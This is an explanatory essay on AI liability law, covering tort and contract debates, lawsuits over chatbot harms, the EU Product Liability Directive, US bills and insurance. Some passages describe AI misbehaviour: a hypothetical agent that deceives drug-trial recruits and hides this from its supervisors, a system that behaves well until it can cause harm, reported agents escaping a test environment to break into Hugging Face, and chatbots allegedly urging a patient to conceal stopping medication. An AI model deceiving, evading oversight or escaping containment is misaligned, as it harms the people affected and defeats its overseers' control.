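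Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), replied that this is too little evidence for abolishing a whole body of law. Few researchers had studied the question, and aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. An aircraft maker has to prevent crashes to sell any planes, and a vaccine maker can't easily change the design. Polinsky and Shavell also relied on research by John Graham, who found no measurable effect of liability on deaths in cars. But in his case studies, Graham credited lawsuits with contributing to most of the safety improvements he examined, even though he thought other pressures would eventually have produced them.

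Goldberg and Zipursky's best argument is that markets, regulators and courts depend on one another. Customers may learn of a fault only because somebody sued, and a regulator may act because of news coverage of the lawsuit. Markets can also take years to react. Defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall. Goldberg and Zipursky also ask why, if courts and regulators duplicate each other's work, the courts should be the ones to stop.

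Neither side was writing about AI, but Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports a larger role for liability in AI than in aviation. Their case against lawsuits relies on strong regulation and well-informed customers. American aircraft makers answer to a federal regulator with detailed rules on design and maintenance, while Ramakrishnan calls the regulation of AI model development "anemic". Customers also don't reliably notice how a chatbot affects them. The cost of litigation remains a serious objection, however, and expert disputes over how a model behaves could make AI cases more expensive than most.

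### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball would rather let customers and developers settle most of these questions by contract. Software companies already use contracts to disclaim nearly all liability, and Ball admits in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that consumers have almost no power to change the terms. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate for commercial users of AI agents. A florist's AI might quickly get the developer to promise millions of dollars if the agent goes wrong, while a hospital would get less generous terms because its use is riskier. In return, developers would get protection from tort claims.

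Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, and would probably require developers to publish basic information about their models' training, security and reliability. He thinks contracts would compensate business customers more dependably than lawsuits, which award large sums to a lucky few. Contracts would also avoid some of the legal expense that worries Polinsky and Shavell.

This could work well for the florist, who can compare offers and will notice if the agent orders 4,000 tulips. It would do less for people outside the contract. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for them, but the two parties signing would have little reason to offer much. A reader who commented on the essay made a similar objection, that the hard question is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. If the shield also blocked that person's claim, they would lose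 their only remedy unless lawmakers wrote one into the minimum terms.

Ball offers contracts as only a partial answer. He says they would probably not cover catastrophic risks, and he doubts that liability alone does much to make companies prepare for them. He also discusses compromises that keep more of the existing system, such as protecting a developer from negligence claims if it follows published safety practices.

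### Strict liability or negligence

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that AI should be governed mainly through courts applying tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He was responding to an article in which Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation.

Weil says the three worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. He replies that it would do so only where the risks outweigh the benefits. He adds that a regulator has to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information than a jury, which has at least seen one system fail. He answers their concern that courts change the law too slowly by saying that legislatures could announce the rule in advance, since developers respond to the liability they expect.

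Weil says his opponents accept that strict liability has the advantage of giving developers a reason to look for safety methods beyond established practice. This incentive matters more for AI than for cars, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

Ramakrishnan's 2026 reply focuses on the benefits that strict liability might suppress. Suppose a chatbot's answer to a question about medicine doses is worth $5 on average to the people it helps, does $2 of expected harm because a few people misuse it, and earns the developer $1. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 by answering, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it could answer if a court would find the answer justified.

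Weil would subsidise AI work that benefits the public. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general grant doesn't change the developer's decision about this question, which still earns $1 and costs $2. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would change it, and legislatures are unlikely to create one for every useful kind of answer.

This argument is strong when users pay nothing or when someone else benefits, such as the patient of a doctor who uses the chatbot. It is weaker when users pay, because people who gain $5 from an answer might be willing to pay the developer more than $1 for it, and the price could then cover the harm.

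Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The longer drive puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find it negligent. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that a developer could escape liability in the same way. If no known precaution would have prevented a model's behaviour, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

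Ramakrishnan answers that courts can treat the release itself as careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that released its model despite calling the model's dangerous behaviour impossible to prevent. He is probably right about a model that urges a child to kill himself. But if a model did great good and carried a small risk that nobody could remove, a jury might well call the release reasonable, and its victims would get nothing under negligence.

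The two positions are closer still because Ramakrishnan would change negligence law to help victims. He proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer negligent without further proof. Currently, a victim may need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, and many qualified experts have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. He would also let people recover some financial and emotional losses that negligence law usually excludes, such as money lost to an AI sales agent that commits fraud.

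A more serious problem under both rules is that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a developer from looking for risks. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use to show that the model caused harm and that the company knew it might. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this deterrent is especially dangerous in AI, where society relies on developers to discover what can go wrong.

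Liability can affect how a developer releases a model. If people use the model through the developer's own servers, its records may show who used it for a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it has less control over misuse, but victims will find it harder to prove that the attacker used that model. The developer may therefore gain from the riskier release under strict liability, while under negligence it has to weigh that gain against the chance that a court will call the choice careless.

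Ramakrishnan considers making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate and disclose harm, and making directors personally liable if they don't hire independent auditors before a disaster. He doubts that any of this would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. Because dangerous capabilities have begun to appear, he now wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to let independent experts or officials check that they do.

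### Making near misses expensive

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by charging developers for a catastrophe that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system recruits people for a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the humans and the other AI system supervising it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.

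Ordinary compensatory damages would be $10 million. But the jury also decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, because a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have waited for a chance to do something worse. The expected cost of that risk was 0.2% × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money.

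An award of $2 billion would match the risk only if the system was certain to cause a smaller harm of this kind. If the system instead had one chance in ten of harming someone in a way that led to a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To match the risk, the award would have to be ten times larger, or $20 billion. The developer with $2 billion couldn't even pay Weil's original award in full once the $10 million is added.

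American law is another obstacle, because courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike punitive awards many times the compensation. In this case the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil believes that state courts and legislatures have the power to change these rules. He accepts that juries would find it hard to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the jury had put the risk at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, and it's hard to see what evidence would show which figure was right. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk needs such an estimate.

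Hanson's proposal avoids that estimate by using a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages the owner owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum above zero, which makes the penalty substantial even when the harm was slight, and F is a fixed number above 1. Hanson leaves both for policymakers to choose. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
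- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

If M is $1 million and F is 2, a harm of $10 million costs the owner $11 million when none of the conditions applies, $88 million when three do, and $2.8 billion when all eight do. The drug-trial system acted as an agent and deceived people, and a jury might also find that it had a wide range of tasks. If so, three conditions apply and the award is $88 million, far below Weil's $2.01 billion. F would have to be about 5.7 for the award to match Weil's figure.

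A jury can count conditions more easily than it can estimate a tiny probability, and developers could roughly predict the penalty. But the formula gives every condition equal weight. Many ordinary commercial products now act as agents on a wide range of tasks, so with F at 2, a booking agent that buys the wrong flight would cost its owner four times the basic award. Fighting its owner for control would increase the award for an AI's harm only as much as having a wide range of tasks would.

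Hanson would also require insurance where the harm might exceed the owner's wealth. He later said that most of the extra money should go to a much broader group than the victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said he "could see it actually helping" if countries enforced such a system worldwide.

Both proposals depend on near misses happening and on developers expecting them. Weil concedes that his proposal would not work well if a dangerous AI is unlikely to cause a smaller harm first, and that a developer might prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Both problems would arise with a system that learned to behave well until it could do serious damage.

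### Sharing liability with the people who use AI

Someone other than the developer can often prevent the harm. For example, a doctor who asks an AI whether to operate can check its reasoning before she operates. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether she or the developer should pay when the AI is wrong and she doesn't catch the error.

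In the model, an AI that hallucinates (invents plausible but baseless information) gives a random recommendation. An AI that hallucinates 20% of the time is therefore right 90% of the time, because half of its hallucinations are correct by chance. The doctor can pay to check the recommendation, but will catch only some of the hallucinations. She also cares about her reputation and her patients, so she is worse off when a patient is harmed, even if she isn't liable.

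If the doctor is liable, she checks exactly when checking is worth the effort. But the developer then spends nothing on making the AI more accurate, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for accuracy its customers can't see. In Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies, by contrast, the developer earns higher fees for a safer product.

A liable developer invests in accuracy, but better human checking can weaken its incentive to do so and lead to a less accurate AI. Suppose surgery would harm 30% of patients if doctors always operated, and each harm costs $1 million. If doctors never check the AI's output, each percentage point by which the developer reduces hallucinations saves it $1,500 per patient. If doctors check and catch 60% of the hallucinations, the saving falls to $600.

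Making the developer liable also changes how doctors behave. Many will check the AI's advice too little, because the developer pays for their mistakes. But De Chiara and colleagues find that some may stop using the AI, because they know they won't bother to check its advice and fear for their reputations if it is wrong.

The better rule depends on how good the AI is. As long as human checking is essential, it can be better to make the doctor liable. Once the AI is accurate enough to use unchecked, De Chiara and colleagues find that the developer should be liable, because liability encourages the developer to improve the AI further. They also consider making the developer pay only if the doctor checked. This rule encourages both to take care, but a court would need to know whether the doctor had really checked.

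The model assumes that whoever is liable can pay, which is doubtful for a single doctor without insurance. It also assumes that customers can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who found that making users alone liable is enough if users can pay and can see how much a manufacturer has spent on safety. Independent tests of how often each AI hallucinates could therefore make it safer to leave liability with doctors, because hospitals would pay more for an accurate product. But the tests would have to cover the decisions doctors face, because a good average score may hide frequent errors about a rare disease.

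## What courts have done about AI harms so far

Lawsuits can make developers more careful only if people bring them and courts let them proceed. By early December 2026 at least ten American states had sued OpenAI, as had families and individuals who blame ChatGPT for deaths, delusions or violence. There are no reports so far of a jury finding a chatbot's developer liable for an injury. The cases that went furthest concerned Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and they ended in secret settlements.

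### From a death to a settlement

Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mental health then declined severely, according to the lawsuit described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, Quimbee's case summary for law students, a therapist who did not know about the app thought social media was causing his problems. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last conversation with the chatbot.

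People around him saw that something was wrong, but a professional looking for the cause suspected the wrong product. Without the saved conversations, his family might never have connected his death to Character.AI.

In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its founders and Google. The company asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025, according to the filings listed in the Senate testimony of Garcia (2025). At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if everything in the complaint were true. In May 2025, 15 months after Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway ruled that most of the claims could.

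The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars claims over a chatbot's words. Conway was "not prepared" to treat those words as speech "at this stage", according to *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, an Associated Press report carried by AM 590 The Answer. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so her ruling did not settle whether the First Amendment bars such claims.

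Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, thinks the judge was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that stringing words together is speech. Even if he is right, a court would still have to decide whether the First Amendment blocks a claim about how a company designed its app.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because strict product liability doesn't generally apply to services or ideas. She ruled that it was one for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The missing age checks could therefore count as a defect, but a character's opinions could not. Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strongest for the behaviour that worries people most, such as a chatbot declaring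 its love to a 14-year-old, which is both a form of expression and a result of how a company built and trained the chatbot.

The ruling on Google could affect more companies. Garcia alleged that Google originally built the underlying model, helped integrate it into the app and supplied computing services. Conway let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a faulty component. Goldman warns that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for what a deployer builds with its model, and that developers might respond by refusing to supply outsiders. Such refusals would reduce competition among products, though the liability would also give developers a reason to check whom they supply.

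None of this settled whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal the speech question immediately. The company therefore faced a long, public case before a higher court had to consider its best defence.

On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took effect by 25 November. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

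The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders don't know how much the families received, how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost, or whether the companies promised any changes to the app beyond those already announced. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the deaths cost the companies more than earlier safeguards would have, and the theory of deterrence depends on that comparison. A settlement also leaves no verdict for the next family to cite, and evidence that a trial would have made public may stay private.

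### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Juries have reached verdicts in similar cases about social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for designing their platforms to hook young users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

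Meta made a net profit of about $16 billion in one recent quarter, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). At that rate it earns $6 million in about 50 minutes, and it had to pay only part of the award.

But KGM's case was a test, which courts use to find out how similar claims might fare. About 9,800 injury cases are pending against the four largest social media companies, and an estimated 2,000 of the plaintiffs are school districts. Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* relays these figures from Bloomberg, along with leaked settlements, mostly between $2 million and $2.5 million. If the 7,800 cases not brought by school districts all settled for similar amounts, the total would be between $16 billion and $20 billion, about as much as Meta alone earns in a quarter. The real total could be much lower, because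 test cases may be stronger than average, or higher if each company has to settle separately.

Companies have since avoided a second verdict in Los Angeles by settling with two teenagers. Meta settled around the start of jury selection in October, and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers.

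The first verdict may be overturned on appeal. In the US, Section 230 shields online companies from liability for what other people post, so KGM's lawyers attacked features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In June the trial judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed KGM whatever content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta appealed in July and YouTube less than a week later, as Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026) reports. If they win, the remaining plaintiffs will have much less bargaining power.

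State governments have obtained more money from Meta than any individual has. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that some reports put the total at $18 billion because Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

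About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed. Meta has ten years to pay, so this averages $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 2% of its recent annual profit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow".

The settlement also changes the product. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. They can also choose a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to target them. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, but its reports will apparently be confidential and most of its recommendations non-binding. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place.

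Meta will owe the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules. Its own limits will then tighten too, with the daily allowance falling to one hour. Meta evidently fears that teenagers would otherwise move to its rivals, as an AI developer fears losing users if it alone delays a release. The settlement also allows for a new app, which would have to adopt the rules too if at least 5 million teenagers used it for half an hour a day for four months in a row.

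### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

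Other families later sued, and in early 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together so that one judge could manage them. Of the eight described in the lawyers' request, five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination makes it cheaper for the families to share experts and evidence, but it does not determine whether OpenAI is at fault.

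More suits followed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Two other clients say months of conversation made them psychotic. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine and urged her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). OpenAI says she used a model it has since discontinued. All these allegations are unproven.

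Some of the people suing were never customers. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that in April 2026 a federal judge let both cases continue because what caused her death is a different question from what caused his. The ruling shows that third parties can at least get into court, though it doesn't indicate who will win.

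Plaintiffs can sometimes get help from a court quickly. A woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her sued in April 2026, a day after OpenAI suspended his account. A judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She did not have to prove that she had already been injured to get the order, as she generally would to win damages.

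The states rely mostly on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight complaints share counsel and long identical passages but are separate suits. OpenAI may therefore face conflicting rulings from nine state courts. Consumer protection law works well for harms that are hard to trace, because a state can show that a company misled people without proving what caused any one death.

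In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The suit concerns people who may never have used ChatGPT. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

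In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for such a company. The total would be far larger if a court counted a violation for every consumer who had relied on a misleading statement about safety. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could matter more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the penalties or the other demands.

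### Why an AI developer is hard to beat in court

A broader definition of AI would include the software Tesla trains to help drive its cars. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. She was standing beside a parked car when a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system hit it. Jurors put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. The award included $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

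The jury in that case knew what had killed her, but in most of the chatbot cases, plaintiffs must first show that the product caused the harm. A suicide usually has several causes, and a defendant will look for other causes in the victim's family, school and medical history. Meta responded to the KGM verdict by saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". But plaintiffs don't have to show that a product was the only cause. The KGM jury needed to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, and it did.

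Chat logs give families evidence that victims of other products rarely have. Raine's parents can show a jury what ChatGPT told their son, but the logs don't establish what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently, and experts will disagree about that. Wan's case also includes medical evidence that, according to the complaint, the level of medicine in her body was a fifth of the effective minimum. OpenAI could still argue that she might have stopped taking it anyway.

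Next, the plaintiff has to identify a defect. An engineer can point to the faulty sensor in a household robot, but a language model has no single part that produces bad advice, and the same model may answer one person well and another badly. Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, describes this standard test for products.

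Wan's parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build the one she needed. As proof, they cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid reproducing copyrighted text and don't let users override that ban, but gave less protection against advice on prescription medicine. A court may doubt that the two limits are equally easy to build, because a model that refused every question about medicine would also refuse people it could help.

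Section 230 helps AI developers less than it helps social media companies, because it covers what other people post and a chatbot writes its own replies. The First Amendment is therefore the more serious defence, but no appeals court has yet decided how far it protects developers from claims that their chatbots caused harm.

Contracts are another obstacle, because most chatbots have terms of use that limit what the company owes or send disputes to private arbitration. A Texas mother who testified to the Senate on the same day as Garcia said Character Technologies had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Courts often let minors out of contracts, and terms of use don't normally bind people who never accepted them, such as Suzanne Adams. Adults who did accept them have a harder time getting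 out. Terms can also restrict where a customer may sue, which was the basis of xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair.

Courts are also reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Suppose a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a shopkeeper an $8,000 penalty. She usually could not recover that money under negligence or product liability law. She would have to rely on her contract with the developer, which probably says that she uses the advice at her own risk. The eight states do complain about poor tax advice, but they cite it as an example of deception.

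Claims for distress can face the same difficulty. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims over addiction to online gambling because the state's product liability law required a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Institutions also have trouble recovering the costs they bear from other people's injuries. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health (Curley 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

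### What changes in Europe

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law, which still governs older products.

The directive defines software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's own servers, so Character Technologies' argument about services would fail. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the company was careless. A company remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product through updates, as chatbot developers do.

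Judges get two new powers that matter for AI. They can order a company to disclose evidence if the victim has a plausible case, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the victim shows that it is likely. The company then has to disprove it. Under such a rule, a family like the Raines would still have to persuade a judge that ChatGPT probably contributed to their son's death, but they wouldn't have to explain how the model produced its answers.

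Companies can't use contract terms to avoid this liability. The old law's optional cap of €70 million on a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products no longer exists. Damage now includes medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data.

The directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a European company in Hugging Face's position could not. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage on their own. A developer also escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state decides otherwise. This defence may matter a lot for AI because developers are regularly surprised by what their models do. One of the main attractions of strict liability is that it gives developers an incentive to look for unknown dangers, and the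 defence weakens that incentive.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. This could have helped someone rejected by a biased hiring system. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Such claims still depend on the separate laws of the EU's 27 member states.

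### Bills in the United States

Congress has not written a comparable law. The nearest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a 4 December 2026 article on the news site Transformer. A company in Hugging Face's position might then have a clear claim. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

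Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely more on regulators. Both would let the government block dangerous models, and neither is law. None of the three proposals would override stronger state rules.

An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. This would settle whether AI systems are products, a question Judge Conway answered only in part. Another bill, the RISE Act of June 2025, would instead protect a developer from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses its AI, provided the developer publishes how the system works and where it fails.

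Some states have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has let people injured by a companion chatbot sue for at least $1,000 per violation if the chatbot's operator broke the state's safety rules. Another California law stops defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI acted autonomously.

### What made companies change their products

Companies have changed their products several times since people began to sue, mostly long before any court could have ordered the changes.

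| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources | Garcia sues the same day |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT gets parental controls | The Raines sue in August |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | More suits, a federal inquiry and a new California law |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A dozen suits, and a fall in use to 0.1% of users a day |
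| August 2026 | Meta accepts limits on teenagers' use | Eight days of trial |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI tightens controls on its agents | The Hugging Face break-in |

Lawsuits deserve the most credit in Meta's case. The company settled mid-trial, while its executives were testifying and the states were seeking penalties that could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026). A court can enforce the settlement's new limits on Meta. Engstrom thinks some of these limits would have been hard to get through a legislature.

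The evidence that the Raines' lawsuit prompted ChatGPT's parental controls is more mixed. OpenAI released the controls about five weeks after the family sued, so it had probably started work on some of them earlier. But the suit made Adam Raine's conversations public, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then raised the case directly with Altman. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The suit allowed him to put pressure on the company and gave newspapers a document to quote. Goldberg and Zipursky defended product liability on similar grounds.

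Character.AI's ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won her first ruling. Pressure from governments was much more recent. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company in September 2025, California's governor had signed the chatbot law 16 days before the announcement, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors only the day before. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had a reason not to credit a lawsuit it was still fighting, but the dates support its account. The ban went further than the California law required, perhaps because the company expected stricter laws or more lawsuits from parents whose children had died.

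New laws played little part in OpenAI's response to the break-in. The company had announced stronger controls and more isolated test environments before California sued, and had its own reasons to be alarmed. At most, California's suit can make those promises enforceable in court.

GPT-4o is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI said it withdrew the model because few people used it, and the figures support that, but the company was also defending a dozen lawsuits, many of them about GPT-4o. Bowen Wan died on 12 February 2026, the day before the withdrawal, but OpenAI had announced the date two weeks earlier.

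## Whether insurers can price and limit AI risk

A company that settles a lawsuit over a death pays long after it made the decisions at issue. Character Technologies agreed to settle with Sewell Setzer's mother nearly two years after he died. If the company had needed insurance against such deaths before opening its app to children, it would have paid a premium up front, and its insurer would have had a reason to ask about age checks.

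### How a premium changes behaviour

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm that a court would make it pay for. Its expected damages are $1 million a year, so an insurer that adds 30% for costs and profit charges $1.3 million. A safeguard costing $300,000 a year would halve the risk. If the insurer can check that the company uses it, the premium falls to $650,000, and the company saves $350,000 a year after paying for the safeguard. Managers see the premium in every year's budget, even if they never face a lawsuit.

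An insurer can also inspect a company, require particular safeguards, set a deductible, or refuse to cover it. Refusal can lose the company business when customers expect their suppliers to be insured. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls some kinds of cover practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want to sell to large businesses.

Insurers have priced and limited risk in other industries. American car insurers tested how well cars survive crashes long before the national regulator did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, according to a study that Trout cites. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by what it finds. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes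 how owners of commercial buildings fitted new roofs when their premiums rose.

### Where the mechanism fails

If the insurer can't tell whether the company uses the safeguard, it charges $1.3 million either way. The company then saves nothing by spending $300,000 on the safeguard, because the insurer pays its damages. Without insurance, the safeguard would have saved it $500,000 a year on average, so insurance has made the company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Leaving the company to pay the first $10 million of a claim doesn't solve the problem, because the safeguard would then save it only $100,000. For the safeguard to cover its cost, the company would have to pay at least the first $30 million, which is most of the loss it wanted to insure.

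Checking safeguards is hard with AI. The insurer Zurich North America says the technology changes quickly and that companies can't always identify everything their employees use it for, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*.

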